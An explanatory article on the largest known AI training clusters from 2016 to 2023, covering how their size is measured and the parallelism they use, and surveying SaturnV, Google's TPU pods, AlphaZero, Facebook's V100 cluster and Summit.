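# The largest known AI training clusters, 2016 to 2023

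## What a training cluster is and how its size is measured

An AI training cluster is a large set of processors joined by a fast network so that they can all work on training one model. The processors are accelerators, chips for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of AI computing. They are usually graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA or, at Google, its own tensor processing units (TPUs). Between 2016 and 2023, clusters progressed from the first TPU pods and machines full of NVIDIA's V100 chip to the A100 and H100 clusters behind the language models GPT-4 and Llama. Owners described some of these clusters in detail and others hardly at all, so the available figures include both confirmed ones, which come from an owner or operator, and estimates by outsiders or unnamed sources. "Largest" also has several meanings, and which of two clusters ranks higher can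 depend on whether they are compared by number of chips, arithmetic capacity or megawatts of power.

### Why one model needs thousands of chips

At each step of training, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model, works out how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change to reduce the error, and changes them all. For a large model, this is far too much work for one chip. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model of 2020, would take about 288 years to train on a single V100 GPU. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 GPUs, which would cut the time to about ten and a half days if the work could be split among them with no loss of efficiency.

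Memory is the other obstacle. The saved state of a trillion-parameter model in the same paper took up 13.8 terabytes. An A100 holds at most 80 gigabytes, so the state alone would fill more than 170 of them.

Engineers divide the work in three ways. In data parallelism, each chip holds a copy of the whole model and processes its own share of the batch, and the chips then combine the changes they compute for the model. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the matrices inside each layer, and each computes part of every multiplication. In pipeline parallelism, successive chips hold successive layers, and each passes its results to the next.

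Each method has a limit. Data parallelism can use at most one chip per example in a batch, and GPT-3's batch had 1,536 examples. A pipeline leaves chips idle while it fills and drains. If a batch passes through *p* stages in *m* small portions, the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful time, or 11% for 8 stages and 64 portions. Tensor parallelism requires the most communication, because the chips that share a layer must combine their results four times per layer for every portion. Narayanan and colleagues therefore combined all three. They split their trillion-parameter model across 512 chips, with 8-way tensor parallelism and 64-way pipeline parallelism, and ran six copies side by side, for a total of 3,072 A100s.

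### Inside the server and between servers

The 8 in that arrangement is the number of GPUs in one server. According to NVIDIA, six switch chips in the standard A100 server let its eight GPUs exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second. Traffic to other servers leaves through network cards that each carry up to 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, per second, less than a tenth of the speed inside the server. Tensor parallelism therefore normally stays within one server, while the pipeline and the copies of the model extend across many. On Selene, the NVIDIA supercomputer where Narayanan and colleagues ran their tests, each server had eight such cards for traffic to other servers, one per GPU, and 850 switches in a three-level tree connected the servers.

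The basic layout changed little over the period. *Megatron-LM* (2019) used 512 V100s in 32 servers, with 300 gigabytes per second between GPUs inside a server and 100 between servers. It split a model of 8 billion parameters over eight GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. The H100 server has eight GPUs, with 900 gigabytes per second between them. Tensor parallelism is still in use, and *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) extends it to trillion-parameter training at more than 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

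One of the 2021 experiments shows how much training speed depends on the way work is divided among chips. Narayanan and colleagues took a model of GPT-3's size, kept the batch size fixed, and increased the number of A100s from 384 to 1,536. With a purely data-parallel method, in which chips constantly fetch pieces of the model from one another, the estimated training time fell from 90 days to 74, a 1.2-fold speedup. With the three-way combination, it fell from 84 days to 23, a 3.7-fold speedup.

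### Chips, operations per second, megawatts

The number of chips is the simplest measure of a cluster's size, and often the only one its owner discloses. It works well for comparing clusters that use the same chip, but poorly for comparing different generations of chips.

Peak performance accounts for differences between chip generations. It is the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's advertised maximum rate for each chip, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Power is the number of megawatts the electricity supply must deliver when all the equipment runs at full load. The table shows three clusters with the same peak, 3.12 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, based on NVIDIA's ratings for the V100, A100 and H100.

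| Chip | 16-bit peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Watts per chip | Chips needed | Power of the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 300 | 24,960 | 7.5 MW |
| A100 | 312 | 400 | 10,000 | 4.0 MW |
| H100 | 990 | 700 | about 3,150 | 2.2 MW |

The V100 cluster is eight times the size of the H100 cluster by chip count and more than three times its size by power. Rankings of real machines also depend on the measure used. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of large clusters that the research organization Epoch AI later published. Among the clusters in that dataset in January 2019, the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, which dates from 2013, had the most accelerators (48,000) and the highest power requirement (24 MW), but it was not in the top ten by performance. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ranked first by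 performance, with 27,648 V100s and a power requirement of 13 MW.

Peak performance figures can mislead because they depend on the number format. A chip can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and numbers with fewer bits are less precise but take less memory and less circuitry to multiply. NVIDIA rates one A100 at 19.5 trillion operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit, a 32-fold range. The data sheets also list figures "with sparsity", which are twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip zeros in the model. Ordinary training doesn't benefit from this, so those figures have to be halved.

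Developers trained mostly in 32-bit numbers until the 2010s and moved to 16-bit late in that decade. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes its current database, measures performance in 8-bit operations on the grounds that most frontier training now uses them. The 16-bit figure is fairer for the years up to 2023. Pilz and colleagues chose it as their default because an 8-bit figure would overstate the performance of machines from the early 2020s, when 8-bit training was not yet widespread. They concede that the 16-bit figure misses any gains companies made by switching to 8-bit later, and that developers rarely say which format they used.

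The choice of number format can decide which cluster ranks first. Frontier, Summit's successor at Oak Ridge, has 37,632 AMD chips and a peak of 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit. Using each machine's best format, Epoch AI lists Frontier at 92% of the performance of the cluster Microsoft built for GPT-4. Outsiders believe the GPT-4 cluster used A100s, which run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit. If so, Frontier leads by about 85% in 16-bit.

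Older rankings are even less useful. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by their performance on LINPACK, a test that solves equations using 64-bit numbers. By that measure, Microsoft's Eagle (5.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s) and Japan's Fugaku (4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>) look nearly equal. Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's 8-bit performance at almost seven times Fugaku's, since Fugaku has no GPUs.

Measuring size in megawatts avoids the question of formats. Power is also hard to hide, and Epoch AI now estimates the capacity of undisclosed sites from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. But some owners' power figures cover only the computing equipment, while others cover the whole facility. Pilz and colleagues had no owner's figure for 85% of the systems in their dataset, so they calculated the power themselves. Sites also typically use less power than their capacity, with the large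 AI sites in Epoch AI's current database typically drawing an average of 60 to 80% of it.

### What was installed, what one run used, and where a site ends

Installed size is the number of accelerators in a cluster, and run size is the number used in one reported training run. The two are easy to confuse because a paper about a model usually gives only the run size, while a press release about a building usually gives only the installed size. If a run used 3,000 chips at a single site, the site had at least 3,000 chips, but it may have had another 3,000 running experiments, serving users, or training something else.

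Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters from 2019 to 2025 consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs would have needed. The factor of ten is rough because their estimate of the performance needed uses an assumed efficiency and, for some models, an estimated training duration.

An installed figure also needs a date. Epoch AI treats a cluster as existing once more than 80% of its GPUs are available for training. By default it uses the first date it can confirm this, which is often some months after the machine started.

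Then there is the question of where one cluster stops and the next begins. Pilz and colleagues considered four boundaries:

- all the AI chips in one building;
- all those on one data-center campus;
- all those within a fixed distance, such as two or five miles;
- no limit of distance, so that any set of chips able to train a large model together counts as one system.

They chose the campus as the physical limit of a cluster. A single building would be too narrow a limit, since good links can join chips in neighboring buildings. A fixed distance would require exact locations, which they lacked for most systems. Setting no limit comes closest to what matters for training, and would include the runs that some companies have spread over several campuses. But it requires details of the network that owners almost never publish.

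A single site is one contiguous campus. Pilz and colleagues include clusters whose networks were too weak to train a large model efficiently when they opened, because better networking can be added later for perhaps 10 to 20% of a cluster's cost. They also acknowledge that public reports seldom make the boundary of a site clear, and they marked 20 entries as possibly spanning several campuses and eight more as probably doing so. Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with one on data centers, but the newer one covers few sites that opened before 2024.

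### Three formulas and a worked example

Most estimates of a cluster's size or output come from three multiplications:

- peak performance = chips × peak performance per chip
- power = chips × watts per chip × 2.03 × PUE
- training compute = peak performance × utilization × seconds of training

The 2.03 accounts for computing equipment other than the accelerators, such as ordinary processors, switches and storage. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data center's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment, and it covers cooling and electrical losses. Utilization is the share of peak performance that the training run achieves.

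A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 A100s has a peak of 10,000 × 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup>, or 3.12 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit. The chips draw 400 watts each, or 4 MW in total. Multiplying by 2.03 gives 8.1 MW, and multiplying that by a PUE of 1.18, the value Pilz and colleagues use for 2021, gives about 9.6 MW. If one training run uses the entire cluster for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization, its training compute is about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or FLOP, which is about thirty times that of GPT-3.

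The peak can be calculated exactly from the chip count, but the power is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a later account of the same method, replaces the multiplier of 2.03 with 1.82, which would lower the hypothetical cluster's power to 8.6 MW. Both multipliers can be traced to NVIDIA's servers. An A100 server draws at most 6.5 kW, of which its eight GPUs account for 3.2 kW, a ratio of 2.03. For an H100 server, the figures are 10.2 kW and 5.6 kW, a ratio of 1.82. The older multiplier therefore suits A100 clusters but overstates the power of H100 clusters by about a tenth.

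Neither ratio includes the switches outside the servers, and the PUE of 1.18 is a yearly average, lower than the PUE on a hot day at full load. In a breakdown for newer hardware, Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the servers and assumes a peak PUE of 1.4. With these figures, the hypothetical cluster would need about 13 MW. Any calculated power figure for this period could easily be off by a third.

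Utilization is the least certain number in the third formula, and the 40% is a conventional assumption. Narayanan and colleagues measured 43 to 52% in their main test, on ten models of 1.7 billion to a trillion parameters. But they included calculations that their software repeated to save memory, which made up about a quarter of all operations. Without these repeats the range is 32 to 39%, so 40% is slightly high for an A100 cluster of 2021. At 32%, the 90-day run would yield 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

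Analysts also use the third formula in reverse. They divide a model's training compute by the length of its run and an assumed utilization to estimate the run's peak performance, and from that the number of chips. Any error in the assumed utilization carries over to the chip count. The result covers only the chips used in the run, and the cluster may have had many more installed.

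## 2016 to 2018: the first GPU clusters and TPU pods

In November 2016, a cluster of about 1,000 GPUs ranked 28th among the world's supercomputers. Few researchers could have used all of it to train one model. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis by OpenAI, reports that large training runs from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, and that adding more brought diminishing returns. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers found several ways to use more GPUs effectively, and Google deployed its first chips made for training.

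### NVIDIA's SaturnV

The cluster in 28th place was SaturnV, which NVIDIA built for its own engineers. According to TOP500's *NVIDIA Keeps AI Front and Center at SC16*, it consisted of 124 DGX-1 servers with eight P100s each, or 992 GPUs. The P100 was the generation before the V100. The servers were connected by InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. NVIDIA's infographic *A Leap Forward in Exascale Computing Efficiency* lists 125 servers and 1,000 GPUs, so one server may have been left out of the ranking test. NVIDIA used the machine to develop software for self-driving cars, among other things, according to company text quoted in Guru3D's *NVIDIA Announces Volta Powered SaturnV AI Supercomputer*.

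SaturnV reached 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> 64-bit operations per second on LINPACK, out of a theoretical 4.9 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Press reports sometimes confused the two figures. For example, iTWire's *Nvidia SaturnV sets mark for AI supercomputing* (2016) attributes SaturnV's 28th place on the TOP500 list to the theoretical figure, but TOP500 ranks machines by measured performance. SaturnV's P100 GPUs perform 16-bit operations four times as fast as 64-bit ones, so its 16-bit peak was roughly 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, less than 1% of the peak of 10,000 A100s.

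SaturnV's power figure is unusually reliable for this period because NVIDIA measured it. The servers, switches and storage drew an average of 349.5 kilowatts during the core of the LINPACK run, according to NVIDIA's *The Making of DGX SATURNV*. A large office building might use about as much, while the biggest clusters in 2023 needed tens of megawatts. SaturnV performed 9.46 billion operations per second per watt, which put it first in the efficiency ranking in TOP500's *November 2016*, more than 40% ahead of the leader six months earlier.

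### Google's 800 GPUs

SaturnV had the largest published GPU count of any dedicated AI cluster in these sources for 2016, but larger clusters may have existed. Timothy Prickett Morgan, a journalist who covers large computers, recalled in a 2023 interview that people at a chip conference a decade earlier were all talking about Google's estimated 8,000 GPUs for AI training. This was an outside estimate of the company's total, and the GPUs may not have shared a site or a network.

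Google did publish the size of one very large experiment, which used 800 GPUs at once. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained a small neural network, the controller, to propose designs for image classifiers. They trained each proposed classifier on its own GPU for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled pictures. The controller received a reward based on the classifier's accuracy and adjusted its next proposals. The 800 GPUs trained eight classifiers at a time for each of 100 copies of the controller.

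The search covered 12,800 designs and, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), took three to four weeks. Its best classifier had an error rate of 3.65%, close to the 3.46% of the best human-designed one in the comparison.

This was a huge run for 2016, but it was easy to spread over many chips because each classifier fitted on one GPU and the GPUs exchanged little besides designs, scores and updates to the tiny controller. The experiment therefore shows that Google could give one project 800 GPUs for weeks, but it is much weaker evidence of a cluster that could have trained a single large model.

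### ImageNet in one hour

*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) describes how Facebook researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training took 29 hours on one server with eight P100 GPUs. On 32 servers, with 256 P100s in total, it took one hour, about 90% of the ideal speedup.

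The training method was a greater difficulty than the hardware. With data parallelism, a GPU is underused if its share of the batch is too small. Facebook gave each GPU 32 images, so eight GPUs needed batches of 256 and 256 GPUs needed batches of 8,192. Both setups made 90 passes through the photographs, so the larger batches reduced the number of updates to the model from about 450,000 to about 14,000. If each update stayed the same size, the network learned too little, and its error rate was 41.67% instead of 23.60%.

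Goyal and colleagues fixed this with a method they called the linear scaling rule. When the batch grows by a factor of *k*, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also grows by a factor of *k*. They justified the rule by comparing *k* small updates with one large one. Let *w* be the model's parameters, *η* the learning rate, and *g*<sub>j</sub>(*w*) the average gradient on the *j*-th small batch, which points in the direction in which the error rises fastest.

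- *k* small updates: *w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>0</sub> − *η* [*g*<sub>0</sub>(*w*<sub>0</sub>) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(*w*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *g*<sub>k−1</sub>(*w*<sub>k−1</sub>)]
- one large update at rate *kη*: *w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>0</sub> − *η* [*g*<sub>0</sub>(*w*<sub>0</sub>) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(*w*<sub>0</sub>) + … + *g*<sub>k−1</sub>(*w*<sub>0</sub>)]

The two results are close as long as the gradients barely change over *k* small updates. Early in training, the gradients change quickly and the approximation fails. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five passes. The error rate was 23.74% with this warm-up and 24.84% without it. The eight-GPU baseline had an error rate of 23.60%, and its gap from the warm-up result was about as large as the random variation between runs.

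With this method, the error rate stayed flat up to batches of about 8,000 images and rose to 24.79% at about 16,000. Training broke down beyond about 65,000. At 32 images per GPU, using more than about 256 GPUs therefore required improving the method or accepting a less accurate model. The network did not limit the number of GPUs, because combining the changes to 25 million parameters needed at most about 15 gigabits per second per server, and each server had an ordinary Ethernet card rated at 50.

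Five months later, Akiba and Suzuki, at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, trained the same classifier in 15 minutes on 1,024 P100s, slightly more GPUs than SaturnV had (*Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, 2017). They used batches of about 32,000 images and a different update rule at the start of training. They called their 74.9% accuracy comparable to earlier results, though Facebook had reached 76.3% (reported as 23.74% error).

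### The TPU v2 and v3 pods

Google began work in 2014 on a machine for this kind of closely coordinated training. Its first TPU, in service from about 2015, could only run finished models. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) explains that training takes more computation and memory than running a finished model does, as well as numbers with a wider range, more flexible programming, and much more coordination between chips. A single TPU v2 would have needed two to 16 months to train one of Google's production models, so the architects planned from the start to use hundreds together.

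A TPU v2 pod, first deployed in 2017, had 256 chips in a 16-by-16 grid. Each chip had four links, each carrying 496 gigabits per second in each direction. The links connected neighboring chips and joined the two ends of every row and column, making the grid a two-dimensional torus. Traffic passed from chip to chip, with no central switch.

This layout suits training because most of the traffic is one repeated operation, in which the chips add up their changes to the model and all receive the total. They can do this by passing partial sums along the rows and then the columns. The 32 links between the two halves of the torus had a combined capacity of 15.9 terabits per second, while a standard 64-port InfiniBand switch of the time could carry at most 6.4 terabits per second. The drawback was that a pod's racks had to stand side by side.

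The chips multiplied numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google designed for neural networks. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its precision:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit | 8 | 23 |
| Standard 16-bit | 5 | 10 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 |

Google's engineers found that neural networks tolerate low precision in multiplication but need the wide range of the 32-bit format. In the standard 16-bit format, very small changes to the model can round to zero unless programmers rescale them. The bfloat16 format has the range of the 32-bit format but uses only 16 bits, so programmers could skip the rescaling. Its multiplying circuits were also about half as large as those for the standard 16-bit format. The chips still added the products in 32 bits.

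The TPU v3 followed in 2018. Each chip had twice as many multiplying units and a clock about 1.35 times as fast, which raised its peak 2.7-fold, from about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for the TPU v2 to about 1.22 × 10<sup>14</sup>, almost the same as a V100's. It also drew 1.6 times as much power and needed liquid cooling. A pod now had 1,024 chips. A v2 pod had a lower total peak than SaturnV, but a v3 pod's was about six times SaturnV's.

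Google measured how much of that performance real programs could use, though it was testing its own product. On 1,024 TPU v3 chips, three of six production models reached 99% of the ideal speedup and one reached 96%. The other two, which relied on large lookup tables, reached only 40% and 14%. In a comparison of single chips, the V100 and TPU v3 were about equal on standard benchmarks, but the V100 was slower than even the TPU v2 on Google's own models. This was mainly because Google's programmers had not adapted those models to the V100's 16-bit format, so the models ran in 32-bit at an eighth of the peak speed.

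Much of this detail became public late. Cutress (2020) remarked in *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* that Google often discusses its TPUs well after deploying them.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The best-known large runs of 2017 came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Its AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. One group of machines played games with the current version of the network, searching through 1,600 simulated continuations before each move, while another group trained the network on positions from recent games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports that the training used 64 GPUs, with 19 ordinary servers to store the parameters. Outsiders have had to infer how many chips played the games.

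DeepMind gave both numbers for the successor, AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 TPU v2 chips to train the network (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go. The first-generation TPUs played 21 million games of Go in those 34 hours.

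These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many chips played AlphaGo Zero's games. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, or about 68,000 an hour. AlphaZero played about 618,000 an hour but searched half as many continuations per move, so AlphaZero did about 4.5 times as much searching per hour. If both programs used the same type of chip equally efficiently and their games were about equally long, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,100 first-generation TPUs to play its games.

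The closely connected part of AlphaZero's training run was 64 chips, a quarter of a TPU v2 pod. The other 5,000 chips were first-generation TPUs, which could not train models and were used to play games. Each game was independent of the others, so these chips needed no fast network and could have been in different buildings. Listing AlphaZero as a cluster of 5,064 chips would therefore be misleading.

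The table compares the machines and runs from these years. It gives no peak performance for the GPUs in the architecture search or the first-generation TPUs, which lacked 16-bit floating-point arithmetic.

| Machine or run | Date | Accelerators | Count refers to | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaturnV | 2016 | 992 P100 | Installed size | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Google's architecture search | 2016 | 800 GPUs | Run size | – |
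| Facebook's one-hour run | 2017 | 256 P100 | Run size | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Preferred Networks' 15-minute run | 2017 | 1,024 P100 | Run size | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| AlphaZero, playing games | 2017 | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | Run size | – |
| AlphaZero, training | 2017 | 64 TPU v2 | Run size | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| TPU v2 pod | 2017 | 256 TPU v2 | One pod | 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| TPU v3 pod | 2018 | 1,024 TPU v3 | One pod | 1.25 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

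Outsiders knew the GPU and TPU counts for SaturnV and for the training runs as soon as the owners announced or published them. They knew far less about total fleets, including how many pods Google had at one site. They did not yet know about Facebook's 22,000-GPU cluster, which, like Summit, had more than twenty times as many chips as SaturnV.

### "AI and Compute"

On May 16, 2018, OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the training compute of well-known published results since 2012. It concluded that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. The first version of the post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves. The doubling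 time quickly became a common reference point, and Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast".

OpenAI used two methods and, where it could, checked one against the other:

- Counting operations: operations in one pass of one example through the model × 3, to include the work of computing the changes × number of examples × number of passes through the data.
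- Chip time: the usual product of peak performance, utilization and training time, with utilization normally assumed to be 33% for GPUs.

OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. For AlexNet, which used two GPUs for five to six days, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058. For Google's architecture search, counting operations gave 22, while chip time gave 31, based on 800 NVIDIA K40 GPUs running for 28 days. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend spanning more than five orders of magnitude.

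The main weakness of OpenAI's curve was its choice of runs, especially the last one, AlphaGo Zero. At 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, AlphaGo Zero would have used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. Even if each of its 64 training GPUs had sustained 10 trillion operations per second for all 40 days of its longer run, they would have supplied about 26 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest went into playing games. The steep end of the curve therefore reflected work that is exceptionally easy to spread over many chips, and was little guide to how fast tightly connected clusters were growing. OpenAI said it was deliberately measuring compute per model, not the capacity of the biggest data center.

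Later training runs fell below this trend. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run should have grown about 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Researchers who extended the data to mid-2021 found that training compute had doubled every 6.2 months since 2012, or grown about 3.8 times a year. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading clusters has grown even more slowly, by 2.5 times a year since 2019.

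## 2017 to 2020: V100 machines at Facebook, Oak Ridge and OpenAI

In 2017, NVIDIA introduced the V100, the successor to the P100 used in SaturnV. Its main new feature for AI was the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies two small matrices and adds the product to a third. Over the next three years, Facebook, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Microsoft each built a machine with at least 10,000 V100s.

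In each clock cycle, a tensor core multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations. A V100 has 640 tensor cores, according to NVIDIA, and runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second. Its 16-bit peak is therefore 640 × 128 × 1.53 × 10<sup>9</sup>, or about 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The chip's ordinary circuits reach only 1.57 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 7.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> in 64-bit, so a program had to use 16-bit numbers to get the eightfold gain over 32-bit.

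NVIDIA advertised a gain of more than five times for the V100 over the P100, while Oak Ridge quoted up to 12 times for training. The P100 had no tensor cores and ran 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 32-bit, so the V100's tensor cores were about six times as fast as a P100 working in 16-bit and 12 times as fast as one working in 32-bit.

| Machine | Date | V100s | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | Owner or builder published the GPU count |
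|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's research cluster | Designed 2017 | 22,000 | 2.75 × 10<sup>18</sup> | January 2022 |
| Summit, Oak Ridge | 2018 | 27,648 | 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | June 2018 |
| Microsoft's machine for OpenAI | 2019 or 2020 | 10,000 | 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> | May 2020 |

### Facebook's research cluster

Facebook's cluster had about 130 times the peak performance of SaturnV. Outsiders learned its size only on January 24, 2022, when the company, by then called Meta, announced a successor built from A100s. Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) describes the older machine in one sentence, as having "22,000 NVIDIA V100 Tensor Core GPUs in a single cluster" and running 35,000 training jobs a day. EnterpriseAI's *Facebook Parent Company Meta Builds Massive AI Supercomputer* (2022) remarked that Meta had "quietly detailed" the cluster.

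The count of 22,000 GPUs is confirmed, but it's unclear whether the cluster had all of them in 2017. Meta wrote that it designed the infrastructure that year, but EnterpriseAI reported this as a 2017 launch. Meta also used the present tense for the 22,000 GPUs, so the number may describe the cluster in 2022, after several years of additions. An order of 22,000 would have been very large for the V100 in 2017, when the chip was in its first months of production.

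Facebook's 22,000 GPUs could supply 528,000 GPU-hours a day, an average of at most about 15 for each of the 35,000 daily jobs. That is equivalent to using one eight-GPU server for less than two hours. A few jobs may have been much larger, but most of the work must have consisted of small experiments by many researchers. Meta reported no training run that used the whole cluster.

Researchers could use only open-source and other publicly available data on the V100 cluster. Meta gave the successor stricter privacy controls so that researchers could also train models on data from its own services. Meta's benchmarks suggest that the old network was a weakness too. The software that exchanges data between GPUs ran more than nine times as fast on the successor as on Meta's older machines. Large language models trained three times as fast, even though the successor's first 6,080 A100s had a combined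 peak performance about 30% below that of the 22,000 V100s. Meta didn't say how many GPUs it used in each test, so the results are only a rough guide. It also gave no location, network design or power figure for the V100 cluster.

### Summit

Much more is known about Summit, a public machine that the US Department of Energy unveiled at Oak Ridge on June 8, 2018. The department's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Launches America's New Top Supercomputer for Science* (2018) lists energy, advanced materials and AI among the fields of research Summit was meant for. The main performance figure was 200 petaflop/s (200 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) in the 64-bit arithmetic used for scientific simulation, eight times as much as Oak Ridge's previous machine, Titan.

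Summit had 4,608 servers, each with six V100s and two IBM processors. Fast links connected the GPUs in groups of three, with one processor per group. Each server had two InfiniBand ports of 100 gigabits per second, and the switches formed a tree with enough capacity for all the servers to communicate at full speed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Summit by the Numbers* (2018) lists a power consumption of 13 MW and a cooling water flow of more than 4,000 gallons a minute. The machine occupied 5,600 square feet.

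Summit's 13 MW is its peak power draw. The machine drew 10.1 MW during the LINPACK test, according to the June 2020 list from TOP500 (2020). That is 365 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the machine, compared with 470 watts at peak. The usual estimating formula, with its multiplier of 2.03, gives 609 watts before cooling, which is too high for Summit. At Summit's rates, Facebook's 22,000 V100s would have needed about 8 to 10 MW, plus cooling.

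Summit's 27,648 chips, at 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each, had a combined 16-bit peak of 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Summit System Overview* (2019) lists a slightly lower figure, 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which implies about 119 trillion operations per second for each chip. A footnote in a widely used source, the paper by Pilz and colleagues behind Epoch AI's dataset, lists 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which is ten times too high. This looks like a slip in the exponent. According to the paper's main text, Colossus, a 200,000-GPU cluster that the company xAI was running in 2025, had more than 50 times Summit's performance. Colossus had a peak of 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which is about 57 times the correct figure for Summit but less than 6 times the figure in the footnote.

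Scientists obtained time on Summit by submitting proposals for peer review. Selected projects started in 2018 while Oak Ridge and IBM were still testing the machine, and most of the computing time in 2019 went to teams chosen through an Energy Department program. An AI company could not simply reserve Summit for months the way it could its own cluster.

### The climate run of 2018

In one early project, a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Oak Ridge and NVIDIA used nearly all of Summit to train a neural network to find extreme weather in the output of climate simulations. The network labeled each pixel of a simulated weather map according to whether it belonged to an extreme weather pattern. *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics* (2018) describes two network designs, Tiramisu and DeepLabv3+, which other researchers had developed to label ordinary images.

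The team first ran Tiramisu on 5,300 P100s of the Swiss supercomputer Piz Daint, sustaining 21 petaflop/s at 79% parallel efficiency (the share of the ideal speedup achieved). DeepLabv3+ then ran on 27,360 V100s, 99% of those in Summit, at 90.7% efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic. Facebook's researchers had reached about the same efficiency on ImageNet a year earlier, but with only 256 GPUs.

Switching to 16-bit numbers raised the sustained speed from 325.8 to 999 petaflop/s, with a momentary peak of 1,130. The comparison with the hardware's limits is instructive:

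| Number format | Sustained speed (petaflop/s) | Peak of the 27,360 GPUs (petaflop/s) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 325.8 | 430 | 76% |
| 16-bit | 999 | 3,420 | 29% |

The tensor cores raised the theoretical limit eightfold, but the program ran only three times as fast. Tensor cores speed up only matrix multiplication, so other steps, such as moving data in and out of memory, took up a larger share of the time. This is one reason the peak figures for V100 machines overstate how much faster they were in practice than the earlier P100 machines.

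Supplying the GPUs with data was another difficulty. *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2019) describes this problem in another deep learning project that used nearly all of Summit. Each V100 could process more than 0.5 gigabytes of training data per second, so 27,600 of them needed about 14 terabytes per second. Summit's shared storage could deliver only 2.5 terabytes per second. The project instead read the data from fast drives inside the servers, which supplied 6 gigabytes per second each, or about 28 terabytes per second across the machine.

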